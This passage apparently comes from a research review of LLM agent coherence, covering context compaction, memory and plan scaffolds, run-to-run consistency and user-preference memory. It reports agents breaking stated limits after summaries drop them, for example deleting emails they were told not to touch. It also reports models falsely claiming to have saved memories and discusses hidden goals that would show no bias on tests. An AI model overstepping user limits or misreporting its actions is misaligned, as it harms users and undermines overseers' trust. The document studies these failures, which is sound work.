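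To test this more directly, Salle and colleagues excluded the runs that had cheated before the first compaction. In the rest, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of the cases where the latest summary omitted it and 0.3% of those where the summary kept it. In the real coding sessions, the figures were 29% for omitted instructions and 19% for kept ones, counting only instructions that became relevant again. Either difference between omitted and kept rules could be due to chance.

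A stronger test ensures that the rule comes up. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and ended each session with a request that broke it. Seven models never complied with the request when they had the full history. After one compaction, they complied in 30% of runs. In 81 compacted runs examined more closely, agents broke the rule in 40% of the runs where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, similarly found that violations rose sharply when a summary omitted an agent's limits, but not when it kept them.

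Chen also had models continue from each other's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM's. GLM's good behaviour therefore depended in large part on which model wrote its summaries. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the differences are large.

The effect of compaction also depended on the kind of rule. It raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of norms that models usually learn in training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, by only six points. Agent-level coherence includes keeping to limits that no record states, which the models largely did for norms from their training but did much less for rules they had only read.

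### Instructions that summaries add

A summary can also add instructions that nobody gave. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents and found that 21 require decisions or next steps. The model therefore has to interpret the task as well as record what happened, and the agent later reads those interpretations alongside the facts.

In one AppWorld task, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the right change was to mark meditation as "no". The summary misstated the request as a decision to leave meditation out. The agent then deleted the line, and it failed the task in two of three runs.

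Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a specific entry in a summary, but it had seen support in the apps for only four of those entries. In 15 runs, rewording in the entry had changed the meaning of a constraint. When software removed entries that had no source in the apps' outputs or the previous summary, the share of AppWorld tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three runs rose from 64.3% to 73.2%.

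Language models did the tracing, so the exact counts are uncertain. About 91% of entries without a source were correct, almost the same share as for entries with one. The harm came from a small number of wrong entries that agents acted on.

### Next steps without limits

Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when the user said something like "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

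This fits the prediction that an agent can keep track of its task after losing the limits placed on it. The agent still had the inbox it was sorting and the next step, but it had lost the instruction to wait. However, we can't tell whether an agent would have followed a rule it had lost. A better test of coherence is what the agent does when it can read both the limit and the next steps. When the researchers restated the limit after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Chen's agents, by contrast, never broke a rule that they could read in the full history.

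If a model treated a rule as a commitment, we would expect it to include the rule in its summary when the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex usually included none of its three rules. Claude Opus 4.6 included all three in more than half of its summaries, so this failure is not common to all models.

Designers can avoid relying on the summary by storing constraints separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting constraint to a list, which software attached to every summary. More than 90% of the constraints survived, and the model chose the answer that respected them at least 93% of the time. Chen's software restored the rule word for word after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the same tests.

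Both methods need a rule that somebody has stated. The list would include the librarian's ban on changing the members table, but not her unstated expectation that the agent will ask before changing anything else the county uses.

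## Repeated runs of the same task

If the library agent builds the waiting list correctly once, it may not do so again. An agent that succeeds half the time looks perfect in half of all single trials. Even three successes in a row are weak evidence, because an agent with an 80% success rate produces them about 51% of the time. It would take 14 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that an agent's success rate is at least 80%. Several of the experiments on memory and summaries used three runs or fewer per task, which can be enough to estimate an average over many tasks but not to measure how consistent an agent is on any one of them.

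### The chance that every attempt succeeds

A common measure of steadiness is pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k = *p*^*k*

An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts has a pass^k of about 17% for eight attempts, meaning that all eight succeed about 17% of the time. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which is over 99.99% for the same agent and eight attempts. Pass@k suits cases where somebody can check the attempts and keep a good one, while pass^k suits an agent that works unchecked every day. Unlike the outcome consistency score, (2*p* − 1)², pass^k gives no credit to an agent that fails every time.

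Real attempts are not independent in the way the formula assumes, mainly because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts across a benchmark. Its pass^8, the share of tasks it solves in all eight attempts, is 17% if every task is equally hard for it, but 80% if it always solves four fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result on simulated customer service in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and solved 25% of tasks in all eight. The second figure would have been about 2% if attempts were independent and tasks were equally hard.

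Attempts at the same task can also fail for a shared reason, such as a misleading sentence in the request or a mistake in the test. Memory adds another shared cause, because if the library agent saves "72 hours" to a file that every later run reads, all of those runs may fail.

### Where runs diverge

Some of the variation between runs comes from deliberate randomness in how a model picks its next word. Rabanser and colleagues turned this off where possible and ran each task five times with 15 models. Outcomes still varied, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run. They chose similar kinds of action from run to run but were less consistent about the order.

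Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 short office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Across repeated runs, the sequences of tools the agents used scored 0.87 for similarity, where 1 means identical, and the inputs they gave those tools, such as search terms, scored 0.69. Only variation in the tool sequences predicted mistakes. Models completed 90.2% of runs correctly where their tool sequences were more consistent, compared with 61.2% where they were less consistent.

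Vague requests lowered the similarity of the details from 0.72 to 0.52. A plan or progress file might therefore make runs more alike by settling details that the request leaves open, though Yagubyan did not test this. In the study, 60% of first divergences came in the first two steps, which is less surprising given that even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls.

### A note-taking tool on 396 tasks

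Khanal and colleagues compared agents with and without a memory on a much larger scale. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, each of which would take a person from a few minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, and 23,392 runs were usable.

One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. The other added a tool for saving notes, and the software put all the saved notes into the standing prompt at every turn. The table shows average scores on tasks that take a person more than half an hour.

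| Model | Without notes | With notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.76 | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
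| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

Khanal and colleagues count six models as harmed and four as unaffected, although GLM-4.5 Air, in the first group, and DeepSeek V3, in the second, have the same rounded loss. No model gained, which would be unlikely if the notes made no difference on average. The losses for individual models are less certain because the paper gives no error bars for them. In a trial with 19 tasks, the largest losses were 0.13 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.09 for Qwen3 32B, and both nearly disappeared in the full study.

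Taking notes probably hurt because it used up steps and the growing notes took up space in the context window. The notes also added little, since most repeated text the agent could already see in its conversation history, and none carried over to later sessions because each run started afresh. The paper's claim that memory scaffolds "universally hurt" is too broad for a test of one simple design. Structured memories that select what the agent sees, like those that raised profits in the courier simulation, work differently.

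The scores don't measure run-to-run consistency either, because they are averages that include partial credit. In one bug-fixing task, for example, an agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for the fix, and 0.20 each for preserving the data and passing the tests. An agent that scores 0.7 on every run gets the same average as one that scores 1 on seven runs out of ten and 0 on the other three. The paper defines pass^k, but its tables don't report it for either scaffold.

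Its variance ratio compares how much success varies across longer tasks with how much it varies across shorter ones, so it doesn't measure variation between repeats of the same task. The ratio also largely follows from average success rates. A yes-or-no result with success rate *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). MiniMax M2.5 succeeded in 93.9% of runs on the shorter tasks and 83.2% on the longer ones, which gives variances of 0.057 and 0.140 and a ratio of about 2.4, compared with the reported 2.60.

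Another of the paper's measures is meant to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops behaving coherently. It flags a run when the agent's last five tool calls are varied enough, which at the chosen threshold means at least four different tools. But it could also flag an agent for listing a folder, reading a file, changing it and running the tests, and it would never flag an agent that repeated one useless call. On the longest tasks, the measure most often flagged DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, which also had the highest scores.

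### Other repeated runs with and without notes

In 2025, Anthropic published pass^k results for a "think" tool, which lets a model write down its reasoning between actions. The text stays in the context for the rest of the run, much like ReAct's thoughts. In the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, handled requests from airline customers under four setups.

| Setup | One attempt succeeds | All five succeed |
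|---|---|---|
| No tool | 33.2% | 10.0% |
| Think tool | 40.4% | 10.0% |
| Longer thinking before answering | 41.2% | 16.0% |
| Think tool and tailored instructions | 58.4% | 34.0% |

The tool alone raised the average but didn't make five successes in a row more likely. The tailored instructions, which told the model to list the rules that applied to each request, came with a large gain in both measures. No setup had the instructions without the tool, so the instructions may account for most of that gain. The scores are also rough because later work found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, as Rabanser and colleagues note.

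In Min and Chen's AppWorld tests, summaries reduced steadiness more than average success. Stored lessons can instead make an agent more consistent by making it fail every time. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 ten times on abstract grid puzzles. The researchers picked out 33 puzzles that the model solved in at least half of its runs without memory. When the model kept a memory that it repeatedly condensed and rewrote, it failed a third of these puzzles in all ten runs on its first pass, and 40% by the tenth pass. A model with an even chance of solving a puzzle would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand, so chance can't explain this. On a puzzle where success falls from 50% to zero, the outcome consistency score rises from 0 to 1.

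The way an agent reads its memory can also add variation. *MEME* (2026) repeated its tests of four memory systems five times, and results varied most for the system in which a model makes several calls to search the memory for each question. The comparison did not include a system without memory.

Studies of notes and memory use a few quite different designs, and only some report whether all repeats succeeded. Evidence on written plans is harder to find. A useful test would separate runs that share one plan from runs in which the agent writes a new plan each time, because the new plans could differ as much as the runs themselves.

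### The same mistake or a different one

Counting successes doesn't reveal whether an agent's failures resemble one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. If the library agent sets the limit at 72 hours in every run, its error is all bias. If it sets 72 hours in one run, three working days in another and closing time in a third, much of its error is variance. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so 0 means the model always makes the same mistake.

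For coding, the researchers apply this to unit tests, which check separate parts of a program. Suppose an agent's code passes a test in a fraction *q* of runs. The error is 1 − *q*, the squared bias is (1 − *q*)² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so the incoherence on that test is *q*. Over many tests, the measure is roughly the chance that a rerun would pass a test the agent has failed. It doesn't show whether two failed runs had the same bug.

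Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models at least 30 times per question on science and general-knowledge questions, bug fixes and questions about AI safety, though not every model did every task. The coding agent was a plain loop, so the study did not test memory or plans. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer runs were more incoherent but similarly accurate. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of length, because a question may have one answer that needs only a short argument and several that need a longer one.

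The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed about the same or rose. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They call the link with intelligence "inconsistent" and the effect of length their most robust finding.

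Averaging several answers reduces incoherence because it divides the variance by the number of answers and doesn't change the bias. If squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, incoherence is 0.75. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and incoherence to about 0.23. An agent that sends emails or deletes files can't average those actions. Allowing more reasoning also reduced incoherence slightly on the science questions, except in Claude Sonnet 4.

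### Whether variance shows that a system has no goal

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics have questioned whether the paper's measure, incoherence, supports this. Incoherence is a share of a model's error, so a model that almost never errs can still score close to 1. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that such a model would still be safer, because any unintended goal it pursued would change between runs and over time. But a model that pursued one stable goal and made random slips would get the same score.

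Bias isn't good evidence of a goal either. A model that lacks a fact may give the same wrong answer every time, and a broken program that always prints the same word has an incoherence of zero. Varied behaviour can also be part of a strategy, as when a poker player bluffs unpredictably. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't easily measure open-ended or hidden goals, because it needs a known right answer. For example, a model that behaved well on every test but pursued a different goal elsewhere would show no bias on the tests.

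The measure also compares separate runs, while goal drift happens within a single run. An agent could interpret its task differently in each run but stick to that interpretation until the end, and it would look highly incoherent on this measure. Another agent could look coherent because it drifts towards the same wrong goal at about the same point every time.

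## Comparisons of weak and strong models

Plans and notes could matter less as models improve, because a better model makes fewer of the mistakes they are meant to prevent. They could also matter more, because a better model writes more useful notes and uses them better. Studies from 2026 support both possibilities, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the aids did and how hard the tasks were.

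### Gains in points and room to improve

*MAPLE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates an Android phone by looking at screenshots. Its working memory holds notes for the current task, such as text to paste later, and the software clears it when the task ends. Its playbook holds facts about how apps behave, such as which icon opens a menu. After each action, the model compares the new screen with the previous one and writes down what the action did. The software adds this to the playbook and retrieves it when a similar task leads to a similar screen.

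The researchers compared this agent with a simpler one that used the same model but had no working memory or playbook and did not have to predict the effect of each action. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on AndroidWorld (116 tasks) and MobileWorld (161 harder tasks, many involving several apps).

| Model | AndroidWorld, simple agent | AndroidWorld, MAPLE | MobileWorld, simple agent | MobileWorld, MAPLE |
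|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 45.3 | 51.7 | 14.3 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 55.6 | 60.8 | 25.5 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 59.0 | 65.0 | 31.7 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.6 | 75.9 | 53.4 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 77.0 | 80.0 | 62.7 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.6 | 81.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

On MobileWorld, the four weaker models improved but the two strongest did not. However, Gemini 3.6 Flash completed only five fewer tasks there, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed only five more on AndroidWorld. The paper gives no error bars, so either difference could be due to chance.

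Counting gains in points also favours weak models, which have more failures to fix. An alternative is to ask what share of the failures an aid removed:

share of failures removed = (score with aid − score without) / (100 − score without)

On AndroidWorld, Gemma gained 6.4 points and Opus gained 4.3 points, which reduced Gemma's failures by 12% and Opus's by 19%. By this measure, the benefit was no smaller for the stronger model. It was smaller for stronger models on MobileWorld, even though the two strongest still failed more than a third of the tasks and so had plenty of room to improve.

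The choice of measure matters just as much in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, where Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds to help weaker ones answer 3,900 questions about what people believe or want in various situations. Each builder model saw 5% of the questions with their answers and could write any prompts, rules or code. With scaffolds from the same five builders, GPT-5.4 mini's average score rose from 48.8% to 75.0%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 76.1% to 87.1%. The weaker model gained more than twice as many points, but the scaffolds removed nearly the same share of each model's errors, 51% for the weaker and 46% for the stronger.

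Qian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between room for improvement and gains. Some of that correlation is built in, because a low starting score increases both. If software answered every question by itself, all models would end with the same score and the weakest would gain the most. Some scaffolds came close to this, so the system improved but the weaker model contributed almost nothing. One that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote used code and fixed rules for essentially every question, and it scored 87.9%.

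The scaffolds also lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score in nine of 20 combinations of builder and question set, mostly where it had already done well. They never lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score. New instructions can raise the score of a model that already gets 98% of answers right by at most two percentage points, but they can lower it by much more.

### Easy and hard questions

Before running the tests for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered a prediction that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models. The tests compared three scaffolds on questions from GAIA, the web-research benchmark. The first was a plain ReAct loop. In the second, the model wrote a full plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The table shows the gap between each Claude model's best and worst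 scaffold, in percentage points.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |

The prediction held on the easier questions, where Opus scored at least 80% with every scaffold, but failed on the harder ones, where Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude runs that a software fault interrupted. If those runs count as failures, the gaps on the harder questions are 20, 10 and 14 points.

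A gap can also arise because a scaffold hurts a model. On the easier questions, Haiku got 22.6% right when it planned first, far below its scores with the other two scaffolds. Planning ahead seems to have hurt the weakest model on easy questions and helped the strongest on hard ones.

Starace concludes that the gap is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve. The data support this modest claim, but they don't show that plans or reviews caused the gap. The ReAct agent had a web browser instead of the search tool the other two had, and it had no text editor. The two scaffolds that shared a set of tools helped Opus by similar amounts, so the tools could explain much of their lead over ReAct. All the models also ran with reasoning turned off, which may have made a written plan more valuable than in normal use. GPT-5.5, another leading model, had gaps of only four points on the easier questions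 and six on the harder ones.

### Aids that replace a skill and aids that need one

Some aids make up for one particular weakness. Engineers at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work too early as it approached its context limit, a behavior sometimes called "context anxiety". They dealt with this form of abandonment by adding context resets. When they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold, the behavior was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic gives no figures for how often either model stopped early. Opus 4.5 was both newer and from a more capable line of models, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

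Other aids have also become unnecessary. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models struggled with the game Pokémon FireRed even with extra software to help them, while Claude Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone. Old aids can also cause problems. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic advises developers to remove the checking instructions they wrote for earlier models, because those instructions make Claude Opus 5 check its work too much.

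A memory file can hold information that the model would otherwise lose, but the model has to choose what to write, keep it accurate and recognise when it applies. A stronger model may be better at all of this. In its June 2026 announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that lasting memory stored in files improved the model's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

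This is the clearest claim that the benefit of memory is growing, but there is little evidence for it. The announcement gives no scores or number of games, so the improvements being compared could be six points and two, or 30 and ten. The company was also describing a product it was launching. The claim does fit Cheng and colleagues' memory transplant, in which two weaker models won no games of the sequel with notes developed for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

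*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on household chores in a simulator, such as washing a mug and putting it away. At each turn, the model saw the scene before and after its last action, a list of its past actions and its latest plan. If it noticed a dirty plate and then turned to fetch a sponge, it would soon lose sight of the plate. The researchers therefore had it write a list of "things to remember" for the next turn, and then tested the agents without these reminders.

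| Model | Success with recap | Success without recap | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.8% | 61.1% | +7.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 32.4% | 29.6% | +2.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 30.6% | 27.8% | +2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 29.9% | −6.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.4% | 12.5% | −5.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.8% | 9.0% | −3.2 |

The three stronger models did better with the recap and the three weaker ones did worse. If three gains and three losses had fallen among the six models at random, all three gains would have gone to the stronger models only one time in 20. But several of the differences are small (2.8 points is three tasks out of 108), and scores varied between runs. Tupini and colleagues draw no strong conclusion. They also did not run this test on their three best models, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, so it doesn't show whether the recap helps those models too.

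A recap could hurt a weak model by preserving its mistakes. The model wrote each recap before it had the result of its next action, and the prompt instructed it not to record that result as a fact. A model that did not follow this instruction might write that it was holding a mug it had failed to pick up. However, the researchers thought the recaps looked good and did not measure how often they were wrong.

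One of the *MAPLE* experiments tests the role of skill more directly, because it used the same model throughout. With little time to think, Gemini 3 Flash-Lite completed 29.2% of MobileWorld tasks as a simple agent and 22.4% with the memories. With more thinking, it completed 31.7% as a simple agent and 39.1% with the memories. The memories therefore lowered the completion rate when the model had little time to think and raised it when the model had more. Without the memories, the extra thinking added only 2.5 percentage points.

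Whether notes help depends on more than a model's skill. Kimi K2.5 gained the most from its recap in the household simulator but lost the most in Khanal and colleagues' ten-model test of a note-taking tool. The notes in that test mostly repeated text still in the model's context, while the recap could preserve details from images that were no longer there. Notes probably help a strong model only when they contain something it can't easily find elsewhere.

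### Commercial scaffolds and specialised ones

In February 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared two commercial coding scaffolds with its own simpler ones. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in a ReAct loop. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step. Claude Code and Codex both tell the agent to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

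Neither commercial scaffold was significantly better than the one METR compared it with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code hardly changed its time horizon. METR notes that people usually check in on these tools as they work, whereas its tests ran without a user. GPT-5 in Codex still often ended by offering further help.

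The scaffolds also differed in their tools and prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the to-do list. It also doesn't show that commercial scaffolds have become less useful as models improved, because METR saw no major improvement in April 2025 either, when it tried Claude Code with the much weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models on eight benchmarks. After they accounted for the benchmark and the cost of each run, differences between scaffolds explained more of the remaining variation in scores than differences between models did. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold produced the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

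These findings are compatible with METR's, because most of the scaffolds in the leaderboard data were built for a single benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues compared them with one general scaffold, in which the model acts only by writing Python code, and they caution that a different baseline would give different results. The specialised scaffolds may also fit their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere. Accounting for cost probably makes the models look less important, because stronger models tend to cost more and some of their advantage is attributed to price.

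The estimate also gives little information about memory or plans in particular, because the researchers could not separate their effects from those of tools, prompts, voting among several answers and other parts of a scaffold. They did not have enough data over time to tell whether scaffolds are becoming more or less important. They expect scaffolds to remain important, but present this as their own view.

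### Training on a particular scaffold

A scaffold can suit one model better than another for reasons unrelated to how strong the models are. In the leaderboard data, moving to a specialised scaffold on GAIA helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that companies may gain an advantage by training models inside their own scaffolds, and note that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark.

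Other comparisons show little sign of such an advantage. METR found none for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Qian and colleagues compared scaffolds that models wrote in their own company's coding tool with scaffolds the same models wrote in Cursor, another company's tool. Those written in the company's own tool scored 1.3 points higher on average and were better in five of eight comparisons, which is consistent with chance.

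*AgentSpec* found that structured memories helped or hurt a small model depending on how it had been trained. A later model may therefore benefit from an aid that an earlier one could not use.

### Rigid rules and free notes

Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for why their two strongest models gained nothing on MobileWorld. They think these models succeed partly by exploring, and that playbook rules stop them from trying other routes. Consistent with this, both models took about one step fewer per task with the memories, but they also took fewer steps on AndroidWorld, where they completed more tasks. The rules were also less strict than the explanation suggests, because Wang and colleagues' prompt ranked playbook tips below the goal, the evidence on the screen and general advice, and included an instruction to ignore the tips if the agent saw a simpler route.

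One could test this explanation by removing the playbook and keeping the working memory, which held the agent's free-form notes. The researchers changed both together, so they can't tell whether the playbook's rules caused the harm.

Strict rules were useful elsewhere in the same study. In 44 MobileWorld tasks, the request left out information the agent needed. The researchers gave the simple agent three rules about when it had to stop and ask the user. With Gemini 3 Flash as the model, it then solved 23 of these tasks, up from 14. Such rules may help because the agent can't learn what the user wants by exploring the phone.

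An agent can also follow its own plan too rigidly. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan in Claude Code and found at the last step that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway instead of going back. METR suggests that the model may tend to avoid unticking finished items. In Bratman's terms, the plan was stable enough, but the agent failed to reconsider it when it had good reason to. A single run can't show how common this is, or whether stronger models do it less.

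### Success and consistency

Nearly all of these studies measured success. The phone and household studies counted completed tasks, and Qian and colleagues counted correct answers. Starace ran each question three times but reported average accuracy, not how often a model answered a question correctly all three times. None measured goal drift, contradiction or broken limits, so an aid that no longer raises a strong model's score may still make the model more consistent.

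Anthropic's account of context resets comes closest to comparing the consistency of weak and strong models, because stopping early is a failure of consistency and the newer model avoided it without resets. Starace also recorded how often agents reached a correct answer after a tool had failed. On the harder questions, they did so in 38% of such runs with ReAct, 57% with the planner, actor and rater, and 51% when they planned first. These are averages over all five models, so they don't show whether recovery in stronger models depends less on the scaffold. They also partly reflect the higher overall accuracy of the two planning scaffolds.

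The library agent shows why the two benefits could change differently. A stronger model might start the program in the third session, notice that it never removes anyone from the queue, and finish the job without a to-do list. But it could not work out through skill alone what the librarian said about closing time, so it would still need a record or have to ask her again. Researchers could measure both effects by giving weak and strong models the same job over several sessions, with and without a progress file, and stating one rule only in the first session. They would count how often the models stopped early and, separately, how often they broke the rule over many runs.

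## Assistants that remember their users across sessions

Suppose the librarian tells her agent on Monday that she likes short answers with no explanation. In the same session, the agent advises her that three days is too short a time to collect a book, and promises to ask before it sends any real emails. On Thursday, she could check whether the agent still gives short answers, which depends on what it has kept about her. She could also check whether it still holds its view and keeps its promise, which depends on what it has kept about itself. Both are called memory, but most experiments test only what the agent has kept about the user.

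### Learning how a user likes to work

Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026), in *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, had agents help 100 simulated users with problems in mathematics, logic, medicine and general knowledge. Each user brought a new problem to each of 20 sessions and had three preferences about how the agent should behave, such as putting the key points at the end. The model that played the user kept a draft answer and updated it only when a reply was helpful and fitted the preferences. If a reply broke a preference, the user restated that preference. After each session, the agent wrote notes on what the user liked, and the software added them to the agent's system prompt for the next session.

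| Model | Problems solved, without and with memory | Corrections per session, without and with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.2%, 35.2% | 2.67, 2.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0%, 35.5% | 2.63, 2.11 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4%, 45.5% | 3.00, 2.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.8%, 46.4% | 2.98, 1.96 |

With the largest model, memory reduced the number of corrections by about a third, and improvement was fastest in the first five sessions. The rise in problems solved is partly a result of the experiment's design, because these users learned nothing from a reply that broke their preferences. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that a real person can often use a good answer in the wrong format.

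They also ran a study with 19 people, who each did three sessions with a memory agent and three with an ordinary one. Some did only coding tasks, while others did a mix of writing, mathematics and coding. The table shows the median number of turns.

| Tasks | Agent | First session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | With memory | 8 | 6 |
| Coding | Without memory | 8 | 10 |
| Mixed | With memory | 6 | 4 |
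| Mixed | Without memory | 8 | 8 |

In the mixed group, the memory agent was already ahead in the first session, when it had nothing to remember. The change between sessions is therefore a better guide, and it favours memory by four turns in coding and two in mixed tasks. On five-point scales, participants' ratings of how well the memory agent followed and retained preferences rose over the sessions, as did their confidence and satisfaction. However, there were only 19 participants, and they adopted preferences for the study instead of using their own.

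Participants noticed that preferences the agent had learned worked less well than preferences they restated in the session. They also felt that memory was less effective when the tasks were of different kinds.

*π-BENCH* (2026) tests whether earlier sessions save the user from explaining things again. Five simulated professionals, such as a law trainee and a pharmacist, each bring 20 tasks. Their requests leave out requirements, such as how to name a file, that the agent could often work out from earlier sessions. The proactivity score is the share of these requirements that the agent meets or asks about before the user has to supply them. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 67.0%, though it also simulated the users.

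The researchers then removed the earlier sessions from groups of linked tasks and ran only the last task in each group. Across three models, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points, while the completion score fell by only 2.5. The simulated user eventually supplies every missing requirement, so an agent with no history can still finish the job. The history mainly reduced how much the user had to repeat. Sessions also share a folder of files, so some of the benefit may have come from earlier documents rather than the agent's memory of the user.

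### When to ask and when to act

In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what they call interaction preferences, such as how much an agent explains and whether it acts without asking. They based four simulated users on characters from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, changing names and places so that models could not recognise them. Each user had 14 preferences, with separate settings for work and personal life. Over 99 sessions covering four months, the users reacted to what the agent did but never named a setting. Five of each user's settings changed during that period.

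Each agent used one of four memory systems. File memory condenses old conversations into a single text file, which the agent reads in full. The other three search a store for entries that resemble the user's latest message. Simple RAG stores the raw messages, while Mem0 and MemOS, two widely used products, store memories extracted from them. In the final tests, the agent had to choose a setting for each preference. The table shows averages over four models.

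| Memory | Right setting | Right at work and at home | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Simple RAG | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Told the setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choice would get 45.2% of the settings right, so four months of history added almost nothing for the three systems that search. File memory helped agents choose settings and follow changes, but seems to have made them worse at separating work from home. The last two columns cover only 18 preferences that differed between work and home and 20 that changed. The fall from 21.8% to 14.4% is about one of the 18 preferences.

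### Where a preference gets lost

A preference has to pass through several stages before it affects what the agent does, and these studies show failures at each one.

An assistant may never save the user's preference. In Mehri and colleagues' comparison, Mem0 tended to keep facts about the task, while the agent's own notes described how the user liked to be helped. Those notes could also be poor. Qwen2.5 7B solved slightly fewer problems with memory than without it, but after being trained to write fuller notes, it solved 3.4 points more. An agent may also say it has saved a preference when it hasn't. In *Empty Commitments*, four small open-weight models with a tool for storing memories did this in 10.4% of their replies.

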